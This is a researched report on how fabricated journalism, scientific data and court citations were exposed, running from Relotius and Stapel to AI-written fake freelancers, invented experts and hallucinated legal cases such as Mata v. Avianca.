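
By April 2019, *Der Spiegel* had reviewed 49 of Relotius's articles, according to CJR's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019). In *The Relotius Scandal*, a look back after three years, Fehrle wrote that almost all of his texts were incorrect or completely false.

Most of the commission's proposals would have the magazine ask reporters for evidence of what they had previously only described. Reporters would have to photograph the people they write about, supply contact details, prove that they had visited the places they describe, and provide a recording or an approved text of each interview. They would keep this material for at least two years. Each week, an app would pick a page at random, and checkers would ask the article's author for notes, recordings and the telephone numbers of everyone involved, including interpreters and drivers.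 The app would also pick another article that the department would not check, so that every author had to work as if nobody else would catch mistakes. Section heads or checkers, rather than the author, would look into complaints.

The commission expected that under random checks a forger would know discovery was only a matter of time. Suppose that one article is picked at random from each issue of 50, and that a forger publishes 60 articles over several years, never two in the same issue. The chance that none is picked is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. This fairly mild measure would then catch about seven in ten such forgers, provided that the fuller check always worked, but few who had published only once or twice.

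The magazine immediately gave the section's articles to specialist checkers. According to Fehrle, it later adopted stricter rules on research and documentation and opened an ombuds office to follow up tips. She thinks a case like this is no longer really possible if staff follow the rules, or at least that faking has become "much more costly". But Fehrle was judging reforms her own commission had proposed. Her assessment also depends heavily on staff following the rules, and the editors admitted in 2018 that the magazine had checked facts less thoroughly than its own statutes required.

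### Diederik Stapel

Scientists also tend to accept data that a colleague has collected. Diederik Stapel was a prominent social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He would agree on a hypothesis with a colleague or doctoral student, help design a questionnaire, and offer to have it filled in at schools where he said he had contacts. Some weeks later he handed over a file of answers he had made up. *Flawed Science* (2012), a joint report by committees from the three universities where he had worked, established fraud in 55 publications. Several of his doctoral students had based their dissertations on data he had invented.

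His papers passed peer review at many journals, including *Science*. Unlike Glass's notes, his data were analyzed and written up by co-authors, most of whom had no idea that the numbers were false. An editor who asked for the raw data would have received a file. The committees found that the results should have puzzled more people, because effects were unusually large, hypotheses were nearly always confirmed, and respondents hardly ever skipped a question.

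Three doctoral students at Tilburg saw Stapel's data regularly and, over months, collected oddities in them. In the summer of 2011 they took their findings to the head of the department, who informed the rector, Philip Eijlander. When Eijlander wanted to contact the schools where the data had supposedly been collected, Stapel admitted that they did not exist. Until then, sceptics could only ask whether the data looked right, and luck or an honest mistake could have explained the oddities, but not the invented schools.

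The committees also heard that others, including professors, had doubted Stapel's data earlier and let the matter drop. The students had far more to lose than the professors, because Stapel was a dean and the students' careers had hardly started.

### Michael LaCour

LaCour's invention was narrower. In December 2014 *Science* published a paper by LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a well-known political scientist at Columbia University. It reported that talking with a gay canvasser on the doorstep for about 20 minutes made voters more favourable to same-sex marriage, and that the effect was still there nine months later. The canvassers and their conversations were real. The evidence of lasting change came from repeated online surveys, which LaCour said a commercial survey company had run.

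The paper passed peer review at one of the world's most selective journals. Before that, Green had found the first results so surprising that he wanted to see them repeated, and LaCour came back with a second experiment that confirmed them. Replication is normally a stronger check than peer review, but here the same person supplied both sets of results. LaCour also made a data file available to other researchers.

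David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, admired the study and wanted to extend it. In their own trial survey, far fewer people agreed to take part than LaCour had reported. They called the survey company to ask how he had recruited so many. The company had no knowledge of the project and no record of the employee LaCour had named as his contact.

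They then examined the data with Peter Aronow of Yale University. Respondents had supposedly rated their feelings about gay people from 0 to 100. The first round of ratings was statistically indistinguishable from the ratings in an earlier national survey by other researchers. The later rounds looked like the first with small random changes added. Real respondents forget their earlier answers, and a few give wildly different ratings from one round to the next, but nobody in LaCour's file did.

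Broockman, Kalla and Aronow published their findings in May 2015, and Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. LaCour said he had accidentally deleted the original survey data, but the company whose software he said he had used found no sign of a deletion. He admitted making false statements about his funding and about payments to respondents, but denied inventing the data. *Science* retracted the paper without his agreement.

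### Surgisphere

Surgisphere, a small American company run by the surgeon Sapan Desai, said it collected patient records from hospitals around the world. In May 2020 it provided the data for two covid-19 papers, one in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and one in *The Lancet*. The *Lancet* paper covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals and reported that those given the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine part of a large trial. Nobody outside the company is known to have seen the underlying records, and the database as the papers described it very probably did not exist.

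Both journals peer-reviewed the papers. Desai's co-authors included an eminent Harvard cardiologist, which presumably reassured the reviewers somewhat. But the co-authors had worked from Surgisphere's summaries and had not seen the records either. The size of the study impressed readers, though it also meant that hundreds of hospitals could have confirmed or denied taking part if the paper had named them.

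More than 100 clinicians and statisticians signed an open letter listing problems in the *Lancet* paper. For example, patients on different continents were suspiciously similar in their other illnesses. The Guardian noticed that the paper reported 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the official national count was 67. Surgisphere answered that it had filed an Asian hospital under Australia by mistake. Large hospitals in Melbourne and Sydney told the newspaper they had never heard of the company. Desai's co-authors then commissioned an independent audit, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full data, citing its agreements with clients. On 4 June, 13 days after the *Lancet* paper appeared, both journals retracted their papers.

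### Outside knowledge, then an outside request

Four of these five frauds began to be exposed when someone knew something about the subject that had not come from the author. Penenberg knew hackers, and Moreno knew how hard it was to get close to a militia. Broockman and Kalla knew how few people answer such surveys because they had just tried one. Stapel's students had seen his results year after year, while a journal reviewer would have seen only a single manuscript. The same text had seemed plausible to gatekeepers who knew less or saw only one example of the author's work.

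Suspicion alone did not settle any of these cases, because any surprising result has some innocent explanation. Each case was settled by a request for something the author could not produce by writing, such as a building that had been open on the right day, a school with a telephone, or a survey company's employee. The request had to go to someone other than the author, as Relotius's forged email shows. The email held up for several days against two men speaking on video, and would have held up longer if the magazine had not searched his account. Whenever his editors put an accusation to Relotius, they gave him time to prepare another forgery.

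An institution could also receive accurate information and fail to act on it. The reader who wrote in 2015 and the television crew in Iraq were both right, but nobody with the power to act asked anyone outside the magazine. Moreno succeeded because he made the request himself. He had a strong reason to persist, since his own name was on the article.

Surgisphere broke the pattern because the people who exposed it had never worked with the company or been in a position to watch it. The published numbers first made readers suspicious, and they needed only a public death count to find one of the mistakes. As in the other cases, people then questioned hospitals and demanded the data. The fraud collapsed quickly, probably because the paper had interrupted a trial, which gave many experts an urgent reason to read it closely.

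Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, lost his job in 2002 after other physicists saw the same random noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments. Comparing the graphs was a successful reading check, as was the analysis of LaCour's ratings. Both men seem to have reused existing data, which anyone who had both the source and the copy could recognise. A fabricator who generated fresh numbers each time would not leave that trace, and a false quotation has no numbers to compare.

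Two famous newspaper frauds were discovered in other ways. Janet Cooke of The Washington Post won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981 for a story about an eight-year-old heroin addict who did not exist, and her editors began to question it only after other journalists found false claims in her official biography. Jayson Blair resigned from The New York Times in 2003 after staff at a Texas newspaper recognised their own reporter's work in one of his articles, and the inquiry that followed found invented or copied material in dozens of others. In both cases, someone checked something the fabricator had not expected anyone to check, which raised doubts about the rest.

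### What collections of cases can and cannot show

Five cases prove little, particularly as people remember them partly for their dramatic endings. In *Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science*, Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012) gathered a larger set of known frauds from psychology and the biomedical sciences. They wanted to know whether the Stapel affair was typical before anyone based reforms on it. Theirs was a convenience sample, made up of cases they could readily find. Whistleblowers with inside information exposed most of them. Peer review and attempts to repeat results, which scientists often credit with keeping the scientific record accurate, played a much smaller part.

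A much bigger collection covers fraud by employees against their own organisations. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) uses 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, reported in a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. A tip was the first sign of fraud in 43% of cases, followed by internal audit in 15% and management review in 13%. External auditors first detected very few. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers (21%) or vendors (11%).

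Most of these frauds were thefts, often through false invoices or expenses, and few resembled an invented magazine story. But they show how often fraudsters prepare for an evidence check. Perpetrators created false paper documents in 39% of cases and false electronic ones in 28%, and only 11% made no attempt at concealment. An organisation that asks a suspect for paperwork may therefore be given false records. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

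The figure for tips is weaker evidence about the best way to find fraud than it seems. The association asked each member for the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and accepted only completed investigations in which the member was reasonably sure who had done it. These rules exclude small frauds and unsolved ones. The sample also cannot include frauds that nobody discovered. The ratio of hidden to discovered frauds is unknown, but if one stayed hidden for every one found, tips would have exposed about 21% of all frauds instead of 43%.

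The same gap affects the pattern in the five cases. If colleagues and rivals expose most of the fabricators who are caught, this may be because colleagues and rivals are good at exposing them, or because fabricators without any are rarely caught. Relotius published false stories for years, until his editors assigned another reporter to work on a story with him. Many reporters never have a co-author, and many scientists collect data that nobody will try to collect again.

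The commission at Der Spiegel searched for other forgers and found one more proven case. The author had written 43 pieces for the magazine and its website, and had heavily falsified two. He had taken much of one, published online in 2010, from an article that Der Spiegel printed in 1958, changing Swedish ships into Norwegian ones. The original was in the magazine's archive, but nobody there compared the two until another newspaper caught him with an invented story in January 2019.

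## Invented freelancers and invented sources in newsrooms, 2025 and 2026

Most of the freelancers who have embarrassed newsrooms since 2025 were strangers who dealt with their editors by email, unlike Stephen Glass and Claas Relotius, whose editors knew them personally. Several pitched to many publications at once, so it is possible to compare what different editors checked when the same person pitched to them.

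### Margaux Blanchard

Wired, an American technology magazine, commissioned a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard to write a story about couples who hold their weddings inside video games. In *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* (Press Gazette), Tobitt reported the magazine's account that the editing raised "no alarms" and that Blanchard answered notes promptly and pleasantly. Wired published the story on 7 May 2025, and other outlets, including Mashable, followed it up.

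Over the next few days Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required, and insisted on being paid by PayPal or cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. The editor then looked more closely at the details and wrote to Blanchard again, and the head of the research desk investigated. Wired withdrew the story two weeks after publishing it. One of the people quoted, a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago called Jessica Hu, does not appear to exist.

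First-time contributors to Wired should generally get a fact-check and a second edit from a senior editor, but this story got neither, so the case doesn't show that a fact-check would have failed. The detectors helped little, and the story would have stayed up if the editor had relied on them.

In its May note to readers, Wired said only that the article did not meet its editorial standards, which gave other editors no reason to suspect the author. Blanchard kept pitching, and in early August offered a story to Jacob Furedi, who had recently founded Dispatch, a publication devoted to reporting from the scene. The story was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where forensic teams supposedly trained with real corpses. *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025) describes the exchange. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but otherwise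 suited Dispatch perfectly. He could find no trace of Gravemont and asked how Blanchard had heard of it. Blanchard replied that the town did not advertise itself, and claimed to have pieced the story together from public records requests, former trainees and a miner.

This answer was clever because it made the missing record part of the story's appeal. Furedi then asked to see the records requests. Blanchard ignored the question and proposed a fee of £500 for a five-to-seven-day trip to the town, which does not exist.

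Furedi alerted Press Gazette, which looked for the people named in Blanchard's other articles and found that at least six publications had named people who were invented or untraceable. One article on Disneyland fans mentioned a Kayla Reed with more than 100,000 followers. Press Gazette found a woman of that name with 230 followers, so an editor who searched only for the name would have found a match. Business Insider took down two first-person essays by Blanchard within two and a half hours of Press Gazette's enquiry.

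Personal essays are especially hard to check because they seldom quote anyone an editor could call. After the Blanchard essays, Business Insider deleted at least 34 more articles under 13 bylines, according to The Daily Beast's *Business Insider Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. Techdirt's *Business Insider Pulls 40+ Essays After Getting Conned By AI-Using Scammers* (2025) gave a slightly higher count and reported that the Washington Post and the Daily Beast had linked Blanchard to a much larger operation. Some of the deleted essays contradicted each other. *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025), citing the Daily Beast's review, describes one author who had two daughters and a son in one essay and only sons four months later. Reverse image searches showed that some authors had taken their photographs from elsewhere online. An editor handling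 a single essay would not have seen the contradictions but could have searched for the photograph.

Some editors turned Blanchard down. One, at a longform magazine, told Tobitt that the pitch suited the magazine but was vague, so the editor asked for a reporting plan and a list of sources. The replies repeated the editor's own phrases. The editor rejected the pitch and gave a made-up example of what the magazine had wanted. Blanchard wrote back with a reporting plan that included an interview with the imaginary example. The editor had accidentally shown that Blanchard was tailoring replies with no real reporting behind them.

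Another editor, commenting as "Mike" under Press Gazette's report, had asked Blanchard for samples of her published work. She sent two scholarly papers with her name on them. Some pages in, Mike noticed a different surname at the top of the page. He searched for the titles and found that other people had written both papers, and that Blanchard had pasted her name over theirs on the first page.

### Victoria Goldiee

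At The Local, Hune-Brown's suspicions began with Victoria Goldiee's earlier work. He asked her for articles from the Canadian magazines she had listed. She sent a link to a newsletter published by The Walrus and claimed to write it regularly, but The Walrus told him she did not. During their phone call, Goldiee answered every question cheerfully until Hune-Brown mentioned that a professor quoted in one of her published articles had denied speaking to her, and then she hung up.

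The Local lost only time, but other publications had already printed Goldiee's work. A story in Dwell about filling the empty corners of a living room quoted ten leading designers and architects from several countries, an extraordinary number of interviews for a shopping article. Hune-Brown did the contact checks that these publications had not done, asking people Goldiee had quoted, or their representatives, whether they had spoken to her. The Local printed answers from eight of them. Seven denied having spoken to her or had never heard of her, and one was not sure.

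Some of the people were real, but their jobs were wrong. A climate story for Outrider called Juliet Pinto a professor of psychology, but she is a professor of communications. It also placed a Terry Collins at the University of California, but Hune-Brown could find no climate scientist by that name there. A Terry Collins does direct an institute of green science at Carnegie Mellon University, but he had never communicated with Goldiee. Hune-Brown could not prove that a language model had produced these errors, though they resemble the references in Niimi's test that described a real paper with some details wrong.

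Some of Goldiee's claims were true. A publicist confirmed that a writer of that name had interviewed the actor Nico Santos for Vogue Philippines, so an editor who checked that article would have been reassured. Her Guardian essay about discovering underground music in England quoted nobody, so editors had no sources to contact. Elsewhere she had written as an American and listed herself as living in Nigeria. The Guardian removed the essay pending a review, and Dwell, Outrider and the Scottish law journal also took her articles down.

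Once Hune-Brown's article was published, other editors who searched for Goldiee could find it. In a follow-up interview, The Local reported that the editor of a small Indigenous-led newsroom had assigned Goldiee a story that same week. An American editor was halfway through Goldiee's draft about years of living in a van when one last search for the writer's name turned up the exposé. Before the article, editors had been finding out separately. The website PS had removed two of Goldiee's stories because they borrowed too heavily from articles published elsewhere, but, like Wired, it mentioned only editorial standards in its notes. Its former editor told Hune-Brown that he was the third person to ask about Goldiee in a couple of months.

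### The false Caroline Williams

On 19 June 2026 the news section of the journal *Science* published a story under the name of Caroline Williams, a real science journalist in Britain, about how the heartbeat affects the brain. She had not written it. Someone had used her name and publication record to sell *Science* a story on a subject she might well have covered.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the digital science magazine Undark, reported that the editors at *Science* and the scientists interviewed had communicated with the impostor only by email. John Travis, the managing news editor at *Science*, told him, "We were conned." After the fraud came to light, the AI-text detector Pangram indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft.

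The story was accurate. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, adds that two of the story's quotations came from articles by other writers. The rest seem to have come from real exchanges, since the impostor had emailed scientists Williams had known for years and asked them for comments. The email's tone puzzled one of them, who apparently found it convincing anyway.

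This story would therefore have passed most of a magazine's checks. The facts matched the research, and Williams's earlier articles were genuine. If a fact-checker had called the scientists, they could truthfully have said that they had sent comments to Caroline Williams. Asking them about the two borrowed quotations might have revealed a problem, but the simplest way to expose the fraud was to contact Williams at an address found independently. According to Williams, *Science* also paid the impostor, so its payment procedure did not expose the fraud either.

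On 24 August the impostor pitched a story on mental illness to *Nature*. The pitch was plausible but rambling, and it named no researchers and linked to none of the studies it mentioned. Two experienced editors, one of whom knew Williams personally, needed several rounds of emails to conclude that something was wrong. *Nature*'s features editor, Brendan Maher, then told Williams. Editors at other science magazines had also received pitches, and some alerted her. Undark had rejected the pitch it received only because the idea did not suit the magazine.

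Williams posted a warning to editors on LinkedIn, with screenshots of the impostor's emails. An editor at *Science* saw her posts in mid-September, and on 16 September the journal replaced the story, which had been up for almost three months, with a statement about the impersonation. *Science* learned of the fraud only because the impostor kept pitching to its competitors and Williams made her warning public.

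### An invoice, a phone call and a chicken shop

In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, published an opinion column on the gig economy. Kevin Edwards, who edits its opinion section, noticed nothing unusual until the author sent an invoice under a different name. In the site's *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author*, he describes going back through the emails and finding that every social media link in the author's signature was dead or had never existed, and that an AI tool had generated the portrait. He also searched for the author's name together with a company from the résumé, and found another editor who had identified the same writer as a fake before publishing anything. He then checked other recent submissions and found many more machine-written columns by invented authors, none of which had run.

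Each of these checks takes a few minutes, and Edwards could have done most of them before publication. He had no reason to, because an opinion column contains few claims that need checking and the prose seemed ordinary.

Undark's editors received an elaborate pitch, obviously written by AI, about a 1960s programme that sent men with low IQ scores to fight in Vietnam. They could find nothing the author had published, so they pressed for a video meeting, and the author eventually agreed to a voice call. Zeller and his colleagues spoke to a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch. Other websites had published her work.

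Since 2025, Undark has also required freelancers to tick a box confirming that they have read its ban on AI-generated text. Zeller reports that this has made no difference. Spence's theory predicts this, because ticking the box is as easy for a dishonest writer as for an honest one.

A live check also depends on the submitter being unable to look up answers. A social scientist told Hune-Brown that some recent participants in her paid interviews turned off their cameras and paused for a long time before answering, presumably to consult a chatbot. A phone call would expose someone who has never read the pitch, but it might not expose someone using a chatbot during the call.

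City AM's *Mass hallucinations* describes a pitch from one "Joseph Wales" about spying between London's fried chicken shops. The pitch had vivid scenes and was supposedly based on six weeks undercover. The editor looked up the Stratford branch of Chicken Cottage, where one scene was set, and found that it didn't exist. He asked for a call and heard nothing. Much later, after the editor had traced him to Kenya, the man behind the name agreed to talk. He had written marketing copy for years under the English name until, by his account, he lost the work to AI. He had then used a language model to turn the editor's public request for "big, bold, fun, weird" ideas into a pitch.

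He also said he had got around payment checks for years by using false identification. He is not a reliable source, though a former client confirmed employing a Joseph Wales. If his claim about the false identification is true, invoices like those that exposed Blanchard and the Mississippi columnist would not have exposed him.

At Canada's National Observer, the editor Jimmy Thomson assigned a story on short-term rentals in Indigenous territories because the pitch seemed to come from someone who knew the publication well. The first draft had no characters and no named sources. Thomson ran it through five detectors, which rated about 80% of it as probably machine-written, and he dropped the story. He told Krichel that the story had come close to publication. He later realised that the Washington Post had linked the name on the email to the deleted Business Insider essays.

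| Case | What the fake got past | What exposed it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard at Wired | Editing; two AI-text detectors | Payment details, then research into the people named | After publication |
| Blanchard at Dispatch | Nothing | A search for the town; a request for records | Before assignment |
| Goldiee at The Local | Reading; a search for her name | A search for specific articles; a call to a source; a phone interview | After assignment |
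| Goldiee at Dwell | Editing | Contact checks by an editor elsewhere | After publication |
| False Williams at *Science* | Editing; payment | The real Williams's public warning | After publication |
| False Williams at *Nature* | The first rounds of emails | Editors' doubts, then contact with the real Williams | Before publication |
| Columnist at Mississippi Free Press | Editing | The name on the invoice | After publication |
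| Vietnam pitch at Undark | Nothing | A search for earlier work; a voice call | Before assignment |
| "Joseph Wales" at City AM | A first reading | A search for the restaurant; a refused call | Before assignment |
| Rental story at National Observer | A reading of the pitch | A thin first draft; five AI-text detectors | After assignment |

Editors sometimes became suspicious while reading a text, but they nearly always confirmed the suspicion by looking for evidence elsewhere, which was usually quick. Most editors who published fakes had not looked, or had looked only when it was time to pay the writer. Newsrooms could ask for payment details before assigning a story, which would take almost no extra work but would stop only less prepared impostors.

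Somebody eventually found the fake in each of these cases, as in those listed in *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list kept for Press Gazette and updated to July 2026. The list also covers more than fabrication. It includes an Australian news site, Crikey, that withdrew articles because a real writer had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for editing, and a New York Times article that presented an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as his own words. The list is useful for finding cases, but it cannot show what share of freelance work is false.

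### Invented experts

An honest reporter can also quote someone who does not exist. Reporters looking for comment often post requests on platforms such as Qwoted and ResponseSource, where public relations firms reply on behalf of clients. When an article quotes an invented expert, the client gets a mention and sometimes a link, which helps its website rank in search results. *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, July 2026) identified three more widely published experts who appeared not to exist. *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, September 2026) added a psychology expert, supposedly the "expert in residence" for a website selling art materials.

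The address in the press release leads back to whoever wrote it, so the reporter needs independent evidence that the expert exists, such as an entry in a professional register or a university's staff list. Each article that quotes the expert also makes the search results look more reassuring to the next reporter.

### Published work as a credential

Earlier publication helps invented freelancers in the same way. When Blanchard pitched to Mike, she had to offer stolen papers as clips. By August she could send Furedi a link to a real article on SFGate, a Californian news site. Mike wrote that if he had seen her later bylines in respectable publications, "I might have fallen for it". The Local assigned Goldiee's story partly because of her bylines in The Guardian, The Cut and Architectural Digest.

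Editors treat a byline as evidence that another editor has checked the writer, but often nobody has. A forger needs only one careless publication to get started. If a forger offers invented stories to 20 small outlets, and each has a 5% chance of printing one, the chance that at least one does is 64%. That byline then improves the forger's odds at the next 20, including outlets that would have rejected an unknown writer. An editor who wants evidence from clips has to check one of them properly, for example by calling someone quoted in it, or ask the editor who published it.

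Removing an article does not always stop the fraud. Wired and PS took down articles without a public explanation, and the writers kept pitching. Forgers can also switch to a new name, as the 13 bylines at Business Insider suggest.

Some publishers knowingly use false bylines. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, from late November 2026, recounts the news site Futurism's investigation of a company that had bought dozens of legitimate publications and filled them with articles under more than 50 invented author personas. The company later admitted that the bylines "did not identify real people". No editor was deceived, but a long list of articles in established titles is now a less reliable way to judge a writer. Technology sites have had a similar problem. In September 2026, *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify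 journalists exist* (Waugh, 2026) also raised questions about four more prolific writers, all covering cryptocurrency.

### When the person quoted does not object

A contact check works only if the person quoted recognises the quotation as false and minds enough to tell the editor. Elaine Sutherland, an emeritus professor of law quoted in the Scottish law journal, was clear that she had never spoken to Goldiee, but said the words were "the sort of thing I might say". Sally Augustin, the expert quoted in Dwell, did not mind the words attributed to her. She found no emails from Goldiee but could not be certain that they had never spoken.

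A language model tends to produce this kind of quotation because it draws on what people in that position usually write and say. Experts who talk to many reporters may not remember each conversation. They also have little reason to complain about a sensible remark attributed to them.

So the wording of the check matters. If an editor asks Augustin only whether the quotation is accurate, she may well approve it. The editor needs to ask whether, when and how she spoke to this reporter, and should treat "I don't remember" as a reason to ask the reporter for a recording or an email. Seven of the eight people or representatives who answered Hune-Brown gave a plain denial, so contact checks still catch most invented interviews when editors ask about the interview itself. Sophia Epstein, a former editor at the technology magazine Digital Frontier, began asking writers for identification from their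 interviewees as well. That would be harder to provide for an invented person, but the requirement may also put off real people who don't want to send identification to a stranger.

### What it costs newcomers

Hune-Brown built his career on good pitches, and for 15 years he told journalism students that a good pitch could get work for an unknown writer. The Local's mandate includes developing new writers, and when he assigns seven stories he wants about two to go to newcomers. But Krichel reported that by May 2026 neither Hune-Brown nor Thomson had put out another open call, and both were relying on writers they already knew.

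Other editors describe the same change in themselves. Maher told Zeller that he now has to distrust anyone new who approaches him, and that he hates what this does to junior people in the field. Edwards regrets treating new writers with suspicion, and the Mississippi Free Press now plans to recruit through local networks. Carmine Starnino, editor-in-chief of The Walrus, told Hune-Brown that his magazine was moving towards more experienced writers with an established voice.

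These editors are describing their intentions, and nobody seems to have counted how many newcomers they commission now compared with 2022. When the Reuters Institute asked freelancers and editors how AI was affecting their work, 45 replied. Some blamed AI for a loss of work, some had more work and some saw no change. The sample is too small and self-selected to settle the matter. Still, the editors' accounts are consistent with the shift towards reputation scores that Cui and colleagues found on Freelancer.com.

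The burden probably falls most heavily on honest writers who live far from the publication. Hune-Brown regards it as a red flag if a pitch comes from a different country from the story, which is sensible for a magazine about Toronto but counts against every honest foreign freelancer. He now meets young writers for coffee before they pitch, which helps only those who can get there in person. Thomson would like a portal, perhaps run by the Canadian Association of Journalists, where writers could verify their identity once and then pitch to any editor. This would help unknown writers prove that they are real, but it wouldn't show that they will do the reporting, since the young man who joined The Tyee's video call was a real person with no plans to interview anyone.

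An impostor got into *Science* by using the name of Caroline Williams, who has written about science for years, so commissioning only familiar names would not have prevented it. The real Williams told Zeller that she has no idea how many editors now have her on a mental list of writers to avoid.

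## False citations and fabricated submissions in courts and government

People have put thousands of made-up cases before judges since 2023, and a few have ended up in judges' own orders. Such cases should be among the easiest fabrications to expose. Lawyers in the United States, Britain and Canada support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and databases hold most of those decisions. Courts also have help that a magazine editor judging a pitch usually lacks, because each side in a lawsuit reads the other's arguments and gains by finding fault with them.

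### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the time limit in an international treaty. On 1 March 2023 Mata's lawyers answered with a document that cited several decisions in his favour. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had done the research with ChatGPT, which had invented at least six of the decisions.

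Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. LoDuca looked up none of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and trusted him.

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases. Two weeks later they told the court that they could not find most of them, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's argument. The judge searched too, then ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz supplied copies that ChatGPT had also written.

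One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and the names of three real appeal judges. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". It starts with a claim over one man's death, then describes how an airline kept another man off an overbooked flight. A current model would probably write a more coherent forgery, but checking the court records would expose it just as quickly. The docket number belonged to another case, as did the volume and page number. The appeal court's clerk confirmed that nobody called Varghese had been a party to a case there since its electronic records began in 2010.

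Schwartz had tried to find the full text of *Varghese* and failed. He testified that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case, so he supposed this one was unpublished or hard to get. People who have an innocent explanation for a failed search are unlikely to take it as a sign of fabrication, and Margaux Blanchard had given the editor of Dispatch such an explanation for her missing mining town. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a false decision. He noted that the case would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca first raised it.

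Castel attached the false *Varghese* decision to his ruling as a warning, which nearly put it into the legal record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial American legal databases, at first loaded the decision's full text and linked its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days both companies replaced the text with an image that nobody can search or link to. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer.

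### Counting the decisions

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches law at the business school HEC Paris, began a public list of court decisions that deal with false citations because he wanted to know whether such citations were a real problem. The list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although the list includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. Each entry is a decision, which may concern one false citation or 20, and many record only a warning.

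The list had 712 decisions in late December 2025 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026. By 23 November it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. About two-thirds of the decisions come from the United States, partly because court documents there are easier to obtain. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 American entries in 2023, 37 in 2024 and 524 in 2025. There were more in the first seven months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

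| American decisions in the database | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Filed by lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Court imposed a monetary penalty | 97 | 58 |
| Court made a disciplinary referral | 59 | 21 |

Growth seems to have stopped since then. Robert gives worldwide counts for 2026 of 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models, which fits the lower rates of invented references that Topaz and colleagues measured in recent models. Delays in finding decisions may also explain some of it. About 940 decisions on the list date from before 2026, according to Robert's figures, but the list had only 712 at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of them later. He will probably find more from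 this autumn.

People without lawyers file most of the false citations that courts catch. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and found that they accounted for 885 of 1,492 American entries, against 587 for lawyers. The proportion is higher in Canada. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) searched published decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 that flagged a total of 211 non-existent cases. In 87 of the 111 decisions, or 78%, the person responsible had no lawyer. The yearly count rose from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025. Macintosh Zheng is building a tool for checking citations, so he has an interest in the problem, but his count of 211 is probably too low because it excludes false cases that judges did not name in 54 of the decisions. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew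 Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Lawyers caught filing false citations mostly work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University looked up the size of each firm in the 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals that Charlotin had listed by October 2025. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she reports that half of the 129 firms and offices were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. Small practices have less support staff and fewer colleagues to check a draft. But Pfefferkorn also describes the American profession as dominated by small practices, so they would make up a large part of any such list. Finding out which firms are most careless would require comparing them with firms that file similar documents without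 trouble. The list also includes large firms such as K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers.

### Why an opponent helps

In 2025, New York judges learned from the opposing lawyer that the opening brief in a man's mortgage foreclosure appeal cited six non-existent cases. The man's lawyer blamed citation and formatting errors, then cited more fake cases, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake cases.

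An opposing lawyer has good reasons to check the other side's citations. A false one weakens that side's argument and credibility, and a court may order the person responsible to pay for the time spent finding it. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

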